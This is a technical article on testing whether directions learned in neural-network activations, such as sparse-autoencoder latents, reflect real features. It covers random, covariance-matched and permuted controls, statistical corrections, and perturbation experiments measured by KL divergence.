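# Testing whether learned directions in a neural network are real features: random directions, rival dictionaries and reconstruction curves

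## Directions, bases and what counts as an artifact

A neural network processes an input in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers. A language model, which takes text as a sequence of word fragments called tokens, holds one such list for every token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent and how the network computes with them. Researchers in the field often report that a particular direction in the space of these numbers corresponds to a recognisable property, such as the language of a sentence. Automatic methods now produce thousands of such directions. Some look meaningful for reasons unrelated to anything the network does, and researchers need controlled comparisons to identify them.

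### Activations, directions and projections

The list of numbers at one layer and one position is an activation, a vector h with d entries. In language models d often runs to a thousand or more, but three entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that for one token h = (2, 1, 3). A direction is a vector of length one, for instance v = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The projection of h onto v is the dot product:

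v·h = (2/3)·2 + (2/3)·1 + (1/3)·3 = 3

A direction turns every activation into a single number. An experimenter can rank texts by that number and read the highest-ranked ones. If they are all French, v becomes a candidate for a "French" direction. The experimenter can also add a multiple of v to h, run the remaining layers and see whether the output shifts towards French. The coordinate axes are directions too, since projecting onto (1, 0, 0) returns the first entry of h.

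*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current meanings of "feature": single neurons, linear directions, entries of a learned dictionary, and components of a circuit. Testing needs a narrower sense, in which a feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents and uses. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has one direction, but there are known exceptions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which take two dimensions. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that those models use the circles for calendar arithmetic.

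### Why the axes can be arbitrary

Suppose one layer computes the activation h = Ua, where U is a matrix and a is a vector, and the next layer uses h only by computing Wh. For any rotation R, replacing U with RU and W with WR⁻¹ changes the activation to Rh, but the next layer still computes WR⁻¹Rh = Wh. The network's function is therefore unchanged, even though every coordinate of the activation may be different.

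In the three-dimensional example, let R be a quarter turn about the third axis, which sends (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). R turns the activation (2, 1, 3) into (−1, 2, 3) and a row of next-layer weights (1, 1, 0) into (−1, 1, 0). Their product is 3 both before and after the turn. R also turns the direction v, so the activation's projection onto v is still 3. However, the activation's first coordinate changes from 2 to −1, so statements about that coordinate itself do not carry over.

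*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the argument for word embeddings with an arbitrary invertible matrix M in place of R. This is a stronger claim because M, unlike a rotation, can change lengths and angles, so perpendicular directions may not stay perpendicular. Most transformers (the architecture behind current language models) remove part of the freedom to choose M, because they repeatedly divide activations by their overall size, which stretching can change but rotation can't. Still, anyone who compares two directions by their cosine assumes that angles in the network's activation space are meaningful.

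Elementwise nonlinearities break the symmetry. ReLU sets every negative entry of a vector to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, a layer with such a function has a privileged basis, meaning that its coordinates, the neurons, differ from other directions in a way that affects the computation. This gives features some reason to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

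The residual stream, the running sum to which every transformer layer adds its output, has no such function acting on it directly. Its axes should therefore be arbitrary, but in practice they are not, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried to find out why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Other work had reported that a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In their own 200-million-parameter model, whose stream has 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates whose values exceeded a cut-off of 6 at some point. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread over all d coordinates, contributing about 1/√d of its size to each.

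They also measured the kurtosis of the entries within each activation, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, and distributions with heavier tails have higher kurtosis. The entries of a randomly oriented vector behave like Gaussian samples, as do those of sums of such vectors, so activations in a space without a privileged basis should have kurtosis 3. A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that there is no privileged basis, because it could also arise if the features' own values were Gaussian. The trained model's activations had kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

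Two possible causes of the heavy tails were ruled out. Layer normalisation treats coordinates separately to a small degree, but the heavy tails remained in a version without that dependence. Rounding errors also depend on the axes, but rotating all the weights of the finished model changed its loss very little, less than a different random initialisation does. Models trained with fixed random rotations wherever a layer takes from the residual stream or adds to it performed like the original, but their residual streams had kurtosis close to 3. The network therefore did not need outliers aligned with the axes to perform as it did.

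By elimination, the suspected cause was Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 4) therefore produces a step proportional to (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient reads (5, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old axes. The direction in which the weights move therefore depends on the choice of axes. Plain gradient descent steps along the gradient in either case.

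Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 under gradient descent with momentum, although the second run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is one small model, but the contrast is hard to explain by anything other than the optimizer. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) gives the theory for a related symmetry inside attention heads, where two weight matrices matter only through their product, so rotating both changes nothing. Gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo preserve such a rotation throughout training, but Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not, because they apply nonlinear operations to each coordinate separately. Singh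 trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation in each head. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the relative difference between the matrix products was 56%.

How much of this counts as an artifact is partly an open question. The rotated models show that the alignment with the axes isn't necessary, but the vectors behind the outliers may still have a function. *S2D* (2026) goes further and treats the extreme magnitudes themselves as mostly a by-product of optimisation, citing experiments in which a less adaptive version of Adam produced fewer of them. Either way, a coordinate can be large without its size being evidence that it has a function.

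### More features than dimensions

A layer with d dimensions can hold at most d features if their directions are all perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent many more features than this, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This is possible in high dimensions because the number of vectors whose pairwise cosines all stay below some small bound grows exponentially with d. An active feature then produces a small projection on many others, but this interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

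Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect. Each network uses a matrix W to compress a vector x of feature values into h = Wx, then reconstructs x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs keeps the two most important features at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network fits four features as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it fits all five as a regular pentagon. If the pentagon's directions have unit length, one feature active at strength 1 gives projections of 0.31 on its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU sets this interference to zero and leaves the active feature at 0.69.

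The evidence for superposition in large language models is indirect. Most of their neurons respond to several unrelated things, as superposition predicts, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this mixing can arise without superposition, and that methods built on the hypothesis can find interpretable directions even where it is false. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of such mixing. One on-off neuron must help predict the next token when there are four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

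### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition holds, the directions of interest outnumber the dimensions and no set of axes contains them all. A dictionary is a set of directions d₁, …, dₘ, usually with m larger than d, from which sparse sums rebuild the activations. The standard tool for fitting one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two parts. An encoder with matrix E and bias b computes m non-negative numbers, and a decoder with matrix D and bias c rebuilds the activation from them:

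z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c = c + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ

Each entry of z, together with its row of E and its column of D, is a latent. The encoder row decides when the latent is active, and the decoder column dⱼ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Many papers call latents "features", which takes for granted the very thing a test should establish. Training minimises the average over many activations of

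‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and λ sets the price of activity. The second term, the L1 penalty, stands in for what researchers would like to minimise directly, the number of active latents. That count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot follow it. The columns of D normally have to keep length one. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could halve every zⱼ and double every dⱼ, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser. The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active, and several newer designs replace it. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero.

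Two numbers summarise the outcome. L0 is the average count of active latents:

L0 = mean of #{ j : zⱼ ≠ 0 }

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean h̄:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, or 32 per activation dimension. L0 was between 80 and 320, so at most about one latent in 230 is active on an average token.

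The loss rewards only sparse reconstruction and takes no account of what the directions mean or how they affect later layers of the network. Whether the best sparse reconstruction uses the network's own features depends on conditions for uniqueness that real activations may not meet.

### Four kinds of artifact

A direction may score well only because almost any direction would. Two random directions in 1,280 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so a strong feature slightly affects the projections onto most other directions. Selecting the best of many directions inflates the score further. Over 100 texts, the correlation between a projection and an unrelated label has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the best of 1,000 unrelated directions will reach about 0.3 by chance. Repeating the whole measurement, including the selection, on randomly drawn directions checks for both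 effects.

Other directions reflect the data rather than anything the network has learned. French and English texts consist largely of different tokens, so their activations differ even before training. A latent that fires on French may reflect only this difference in the corpus, which can be checked by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, stress that randomising the network and randomising parts of the SAE test different things, although papers tend to cite both as evidence that SAEs fail.

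Some apparent features of a network are artifacts of the method used to fit the dictionary. A sparsity penalty favours one active latent over two, so a latent for words starting with S can fail to activate on "short" because a latent specific to that word has absorbed part of the S-word latent's direction. The network itself may treat "short" like any other S-word. A similar problem arises with the days of the week, which are represented as a circle. An SAE has to cover the circle with several separate directions in one plane, and these need not correspond to any division the network makes. Training a second dictionary from a different random start, or holding part of a dictionary at random values, shows how much the method contributes.

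Finally, a direction may just follow the axes along which activations vary most. Suppose three uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 90, 9 and 1. Keeping only the first gives an explained variance of 0.90, whether or not the network uses it. If the network's decision depends on the third, dropping that coordinate lowers explained variance by only 0.01. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the learned directions with principal components (the perpendicular axes of greatest variance) and with random directions that share the activations' covariance, and by comparing reconstruction error across different numbers of directions.

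One direction can fall under several of these headings, and a check for one may miss another. An outlier coordinate of the kind Adam produces would score higher than uniformly drawn directions on any measure that grows with the size of the projection, and a second dictionary would very likely contain it too. Only the comparison by variance would show that these results are weak evidence of a real feature.

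### What a real feature has to satisfy

Definitions of a feature emphasise different requirements. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the last, which includes reproducibility as a requirement. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature's activation both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. They propose testing whether removing the feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether the feature affects anything else. Together, these definitions suggest that a direction needs to score better than chance, reappear when someone repeats the fit, and play a part in the network's own computation.

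A direction can meet one of these requirements and fail another. High-variance axes recur in every fit whether or not later layers depend on them, and Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence across runs does not by itself validate a latent's meaning. A direction in one layer can also predict sentiment perfectly even if later layers do not use it.

Even a successful intervention can mislead, a problem that Lamsiyah and colleagues take from earlier work by Makelov and others. Suppose a layer's first coordinate is 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones but has no influence on the output. The second coordinate is 0 on every natural input, though changing it would change the output. The third carries the signal that the network uses. Projection onto the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 separates positive from negative texts. To test this direction, an experimenter gives a negative text, with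 first two coordinates (−1, 0), the projection of a positive one, (1, 0). This adds (1, 1) to the pair and yields (0, 1). The output changes, so the direction seems to control sentiment, but the change comes entirely from moving the second coordinate, which never moves on natural inputs.

The opposite error is also possible. If two parts of a network carry the same information, deleting a direction from one may not change the output, even though the network uses that direction on every input.

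## How to choose random directions for a fair comparison

Researchers were comparing learned directions with random ones by 2013. Two early experiments, both on image networks, reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they scored the directions differently.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues ranked held-out images by their projections onto single units and onto random directions, then looked for what the top images shared. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a lower round stroke, and those for one random direction shared a lower left loop. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the top photographs looked as coherent for random directions as for units. The researchers judged the images by eye and gave no counts. They concluded that the meaning lies in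 the space as a whole and that the units are no better than a random basis for finding it.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a score. They used images with pixel-level labels for 1,197 concepts. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations, then compared the regions above the threshold with each concept's labelled regions. The score, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with both counts taken over the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if their IoU exceeds 0.04, and a layer's total is the number of distinct concepts that have a detector.

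They applied this to a layer of 256 units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Then they drew a random rotation Q of the 256-dimensional space and scored the coordinates of Qh instead of those of h. The number of distinct detectors fell by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less. The later layers can undo the rotation, so the network classifies exactly as before. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, and found fewer distinct detectors in both. When they retrained the upper layers of a network from scratch, accuracy reached 51.7% with a rotated representation and 51.9% without rotation.

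Both results can be true because a direction's top few images can look alike even if it is a poor detector over the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues show such cases, including a rotated direction for heads whose top images look highly consistent but whose IoU is lower than the best single unit's. The 0.04 threshold is lenient, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, a later network, few units pass it and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. That weakens the claim that units represent human concepts, but it does not explain the effect of rotation, since the same threshold applies before and after.

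In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the top-examples comparison on a language model and added randomly drawn sentences as a further baseline. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was top-ranked or random. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), 27 of 33 random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 random sets (14%). The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they were not evidence that neurons are special. This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains sentences that resemble one another. The patterns also changed with the corpus. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles in Quora questions and to historical events in Wikipedia.

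### The geometry of one random direction

Dividing a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers by its length gives a direction v drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. The cosine between v and any fixed unit vector u has the same distribution as v's first coordinate, v₁, because rotating the axes to make u the first one doesn't change the distribution of v. The squares of the d coordinates sum to 1 and have equal averages, so v₁² averages 1/d. Since v and −v are equally likely, the cosine has mean 0, and its standard deviation is therefore 1/√d.

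Measurements closely match the formula. For Qwen3-4B, whose activations have 2,560 entries, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0198, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 between random directions and a learned one. For Qwen3-14B, whose activations have 5,120 entries, the formula gives 0.0140, and Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found 0.0141 over 320 draws in *SteerCheck*. The formula applies to a single pair of directions fixed in advance, and the highest cosine between directions from two whole dictionaries is much larger by chance.

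It also does not describe the cosine between two activations, which are far from uniform on the sphere. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found that two random text activations from the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles text and images, have an average cosine of 0.75. A large offset common to all activations produces such similarity. Many learned directions are differences between two mean activations, so the offset cancels.

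Another common measurement is how much of the activations' variance lies along a direction. If Σ is their covariance matrix, the projection onto v has variance vᵀΣv, and the total variance is the trace of Σ, written tr Σ. The share is

share(v) = vᵀΣv / tr Σ

Over isotropic draws, vvᵀ averages I/d, where I is the identity matrix, so the share averages 1/d whatever Σ is. The share's standard deviation is at most about √2/d, so the shares of isotropic controls cluster near a very small value.

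Directions drawn uniformly at random are easy to beat because, in d dimensions, each captures on average only 1/d of the variance. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) fitted directions to annotation scores in five sets of representations. The learned directions captured between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance, more than any of 500 random directions. The random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259% across the five sets, which matches 1/d for roughly 2,040 to 390 dimensions. The learned directions clearly differ from typical random ones, but the axes of greatest variance would also pass this test.

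### Matching the covariance

Isotropic controls hold only the vector's dimension and length fixed. In *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, Quigley (2026) says that scoring above them is weak evidence by itself, and uses covariance-matched samples as the main comparison. Each sample is μ + Lε, where μ is the estimated mean of the activations, L is a matrix such that LLᵀ equals their estimated covariance Σ, and ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. For random directions, it is better to leave out μ, which would tilt every control towards the mean, and to normalise Lε to length one. Korznikov and colleagues drew random dictionary entries this way, with a covariance estimated from 100,000 tokens.

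A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose activations have 100 uncorrelated coordinates. The first has variance 99 and no effect on later layers, and each of the others has variance 1. The total variance is 198, half of it in the first coordinate. Some method returns a direction v with 0.6 in the first coordinate and the remaining 0.8 spread arbitrarily over the others. Its share of the variance is

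(0.36·99 + 0.64·1) / 198 ≈ 0.18

Isotropic draws average 0.01, and only about one in a thousand exceeds 0.06. A draw would need a first coordinate of 0.6 to match v, which practically never happens when the standard deviation is 0.1, so v looks extraordinary even though it is meaningless.

Before normalisation, a covariance-matched draw has a first entry of √99·g, where g is a standard Gaussian number, and the squares of its other 99 entries sum to about 99. After normalisation, the square of its first entry is about g²/(g² + 1). This exceeds 0.36 when |g| is above 0.75, which is true of 45% of draws, so v is an ordinary direction compared with these controls.

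The stricter control can miss directions that the network uses. The second coordinate axis has a share of 1/198, below practically every covariance-matched draw, and would have that share even if the network's decision depended entirely on it. Quigley therefore takes a score above the covariance-matched range as a sign of structure beyond the covariance, but a score inside the range as showing only that the covariance could account for it. In 300-dimensional word embeddings, Quigley estimated that neighbouring words span 26 or 27 dimensions, compared with 61 to 71 for Gaussian samples with the same covariance. A ratio that other work had used as evidence of tree-like structure was within two standard deviations of its null.

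Covariance matching also misses artifacts of the data. One of Quigley's statistics measures how much the neighbourhoods of adjacent words overlap. In embeddings trained with a method called skip-gram, this overlap exceeded its covariance-matched null. Quigley then retrained the embeddings on shuffled text, which keeps each word's frequency but removes its context, and the new embeddings reproduced 91% of the excess. Their excess came from words that were neighbours of very many others. Embeddings of ordinary text have few such words, so the source of their excess is still unknown.

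The covariance has to come from enough activations. With no more samples than dimensions, the estimate has zero variance along some directions, and every control avoids them. Quigley's remedy for small samples is Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which replaces the estimate Σ̂ with

(1 − α)Σ̂ + α(tr Σ̂ / d)·I

for a suitable α between 0 and 1. This restores the missing directions but makes the controls more isotropic than the data. A useful check is the participation ratio, the squared sum of the covariance's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals d when the variance is spread evenly and 1 when a single axis holds it all. In the example above it is about 4, in a space of 100 dimensions. If the ratio in the controls differs clearly from the ratio in the data, the controls have not matched the covariance.

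Covariance matching can also fail when one coordinate holds a large share of the variance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, tested whether certain directions lie in a three-dimensional subspace for moral content. One coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, and one held 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. As a result, nearly all covariance-matched controls pointed along that coordinate. In Qwen, the 95th percentile of their projection onto the subspace was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1, so a real direction could score only slightly higher.

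The main fix is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and recompute both the learned directions and the controls. Another is to remove the dominant coordinates. The two fixes can lead to opposite conclusions. A direction linked to refusing requests scored above the controls after standardisation (0.20 against 0.10) but below them after removal (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Reblitz-Richardson takes such a disagreement as a reason to measure at another token position or with another prompt format.

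Another safeguard is to test a direction that ought to pass. At one position in OLMo-3, directions for moral content that were held out when building the subspace scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random controls' 95th percentile of 0.557. A low score at that position therefore does not show whether a direction belongs to the subspace.

### Controls built from the data or the learned set

Gaussian controls lack the extreme coordinate values that real activations often have. Quigley's permuted control keeps these values by shuffling each coordinate independently across the data, which preserves each coordinate's distribution but destroys the correlations between coordinates. If a learned direction scores higher than the covariance-matched controls but no higher than the permuted ones, heavy-tailed coordinates such as those Adam produces are enough to explain the score.

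When a whole set of directions is being tested, the angles between them can matter, because a set with many near-duplicates covers less of the space than the same number of independent draws. Applying one random rotation Q to every direction preserves these angles, since (Qu)·(Qv) = u·v. Bau and colleagues did this to the coordinate axes, and Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does it to a set of directions tied to vocabulary tokens. Each rotated direction is still individually uniform on the sphere, so the tested set can beat this control by following high-variance axes as easily as it can beat an isotropic one. One rotation also counts as only one random draw, however many directions it is applied to.

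Differences between real activations keep clusters and other structure that a Gaussian misses. Daniel (2024) recommends x₁ − x₂, where both activations come from inputs unrelated to the one under study. If an activation is a constant plus a sum of feature directions, subtracting cancels the constant and leaves a mixture of features. Earlier experiments perturbed an activation x along x₁ − x, which partly erases x. Learned directions do not normally do that. Daniel found in GPT-2 small that directions containing −x change the output more on average, which makes them an unfairly strong control. Because x₁ − x₂ still contains real features, a learned direction that is a real feature may not have a larger effect.

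When a direction is the average difference between paired examples, such as truthful and flattering answers, researchers can recompute it with scrambled labels. Luo and colleagues reversed the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging, which keeps the examples and the procedure but is meant to remove the concept. Much of the original direction remained. Over 320 draws, the cosine between the new and original directions had a standard deviation of 0.577, and it was above 0.5 in a quarter of the draws.

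The reason is that if most of the differences dᵢ lie close to one line, the random signs change how far they add up but not which line they lie on, and normalising restores the length. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the original direction and rms is the root mean square over pairs. More pairs do not reduce it. Four of the 320 scrambled directions had a larger effect on the model's answers than the original, and all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it. The original was in effect losing to near-copies of itself. They recommend publishing these cosines next to any p-value from such a control.

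Random latents from the same dictionary have the same training data, architecture and sparsity as the latent under test. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* used them as a baseline in a small network that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices. Its SAEs found five families of concepts that recurred across training runs. Only the family for moneyness, which relates an option's strike price to the market price, affected the forecast more than randomly chosen latents did, by a factor of 4.49. The other four, when tested singly, had effects at or below the baseline. This control cannot detect a fault common to the whole dictionary, since some latents will beat the rest even if all of them are artifacts, and it is too strict if most latents are real.

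In experiments that change activations, the controls must also match the size of the perturbation.

### From controls to a test

With B controls, the usual p-value for a direction is

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

which is the form that *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025) uses with 100 permutations. The smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1). Five controls, the number in the main analysis of *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), cannot give a p-value below 0.17, though they do estimate the average random effect. Twenty can just reach 0.048. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares each direction with 20 controls of each kind and treats the resulting percentiles as descriptive, which is the right reading at that number.

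Comparing a learned direction with several kinds of control takes more draws, because the p-values have to be corrected for multiple tests. Luo and colleagues compared one direction with isotropic draws, draws from the span of the eight leading principal components, and sign-scrambled directions. They used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, and raises any result that is lower than the previous one to match it. With 100 draws of each kind, the smallest possible corrected value is 3/101, or about 0.03. That is above their threshold of 0.01, so they increased the number to 320. No isotropic or principal-component draw had a larger average effect than the learned direction, so the corrected value for both comparisons was 3/321, or about 0.009, which is below the threshold. Four sign-scrambled draws had a larger effect,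 and the direction failed that comparison with a corrected value of 5/321, or about 0.016.

Some papers report how many standard deviations a score lies above the average control. Quigley does this with 10 draws per null and a threshold of about 3. Ten draws take little compute, but they estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter, and many null distributions are skewed. In the worked example, about 2% of isotropic draws have a variance share more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.13% for a Gaussian distribution. A percentile from several hundred draws avoids the problem.

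Using more random directions does not make up for data points that aren't independent. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tests representations of demographic identity with 12 pairs of personas and 20 questions per pair. Answers within a pair share the personas' quirks, so the paper computes its p-values over the 12 pairs rather than the 240 answers.

Selection is a larger problem, because papers often report the best of thousands of directions. Multiplying the p-value by the number of candidates is a valid correction, but with 10,000 latents, a corrected p-value of 0.05 would require about 200,000 controls. Another method takes less computation: repeat the whole search under shuffled labels, record only the best score each time, and compare the real best score with those. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) did this for the largest difference in a latent's average activation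 between two sets of texts. The observed maximum was 31.55, while the maximum over 200 shuffles averaged 1.43 and never reached the observed value, so p is below 0.005.

Even when the highest score in a search is statistically significant, it overstates the size of the effect, because part of that score is usually luck. *Readable, Faithful, Used*, which searches 1,089 locations in a model, therefore also chooses a location using three prompt templates, scores it on a fourth, and reports the held-out scores as its main results. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) likewise selects SAE latents on one part of its data and evaluates them on another.

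The score used for selection can also introduce an artifact. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* first ranked latents by a ratio: a token's frequency when the latent is active, divided by its frequency in the whole text. If a latent is active on every occurrence of a token, this ratio equals the total number of tokens divided by the number on which the latent is active, so rarely active latents rank highest. The top tokens of the twelve highest-ranked latents occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for a follow-up experiment.

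A researcher who wants a list of good latents can control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false entries in the list. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs, synthetic copies of the latents that keep their correlations with one another but carry no additional information about the label. A latent makes the list if it is sufficiently more useful than its copy for predicting the label. Of 512 highly active latents in Pythia-70M, 129 made the list for sentiment at a target rate of 10%, so about 13 of them may be false. The guarantee assumes that the copies follow the latents' true distribution, but Enkhbayar generates them from a Gaussian approximation, which is a rough fit for values that are never negative and often exactly zero.

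## Testing whether a direction changes the output more than a random one

A direction can score higher than every control on variance or correlation even if no later layer uses it. To test whether later layers use a direction, researchers change an activation along it, run the rest of the network and measure how much the output changes. They need random directions for comparison, because nearly any change to an activation alters the output a little.

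### Measuring the effect

Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α is the length of the perturbation. Ablation replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which sets the projection onto v to zero. For the activation (2, 1, 3) and the direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), the projection is 3, so ablation subtracts (2, 2, 1) and leaves (0, −1, 2).

A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q, summed over all tokens t:

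KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

The KL divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the perturbation changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069, or about 0.085.

The control repeats the measurement with random directions at the same perturbation length. For a small perturbation of length α along a unit vector v, the divergence is roughly ½α²·vᵀFv, where F is a matrix that depends on the input and the later layers. Doubling the length therefore roughly quadruples the divergence, so if the lengths differ, a learned direction can change the output more than the random ones just because its perturbation was longer.

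Ablating a learned direction can affect the output more than ablating a random one simply because it changes the activation more. Suppose an activation has 768 entries and length 50, and its projection onto the learned direction v is 10. Ablating v moves the activation by 10, while ablating a random direction moves it by about 50/√768, or 1.8. If the effect grows with the square of the distance moved, ablating v would have about 31 times the effect even if the network were equally sensitive to both directions. A matched control subtracts 10u for a random unit vector u instead of projecting u out.

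Adding a vector also changes the activation's length, which can itself affect the output. Some researchers therefore rotate the activation towards the direction and measure the perturbation in degrees. Rotation preserves length, so rotating the same activation by equal angles moves it equal distances.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether a model can report the position at which a concept's vector was added to its activations. As a control, it replaced the concept vectors with 600 isotropic random directions of the same length, in 180,000 trials per model. Qwen then named the right position in 0.84% of trials, LLaMA in 6.71% and Gemma in 0%, all far less often than with concept vectors. The models also reported an injection no more often than when nothing was added. Isotropic noise of that size is therefore not enough to produce the reports, though covariance-matched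 noise would be a harder test.

### Plateaus around real activations

A network that computes with features in superposition should suppress the small projections that interference causes, for example by treating anything below a threshold as zero. A random perturbation spreads over many features, so it should be able to grow larger than a perturbation concentrated on a few before it crosses the threshold.

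Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested both halves of this prediction on GPT-2 small. They perturbed the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of ten-token texts. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the KL divergence barely changed until about 40 degrees. When they started from a Gaussian sample with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rose immediately. The flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau.

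In the second experiment, they always started from a real activation and moved it towards either another real activation or a Gaussian sample. The output changed earlier on the way to the other real activation. They used the difference between two real activations as a stand-in for a feature direction, although they estimate that it mixes a few hundred features.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) quantified the second result in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, using 1,000 perturbations of each kind. They moved in steps of 0.5 and recorded the step at which the last layer's activations changed fastest. On average this was step 41.1 towards real activations and step 52.5 towards Gaussian samples, or lengths of about 21 and 26. The standard deviations were about 10 steps, so the two distributions overlap considerably. Targets assembled from SAE latents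 fell in between, at 49.6 when the latents matched the real ones only in how often they are active, and at 43.5 when they also matched the angles to the strongest latent. But when used as starting points, both kinds of assembled activation had weaker plateaus than real activations.

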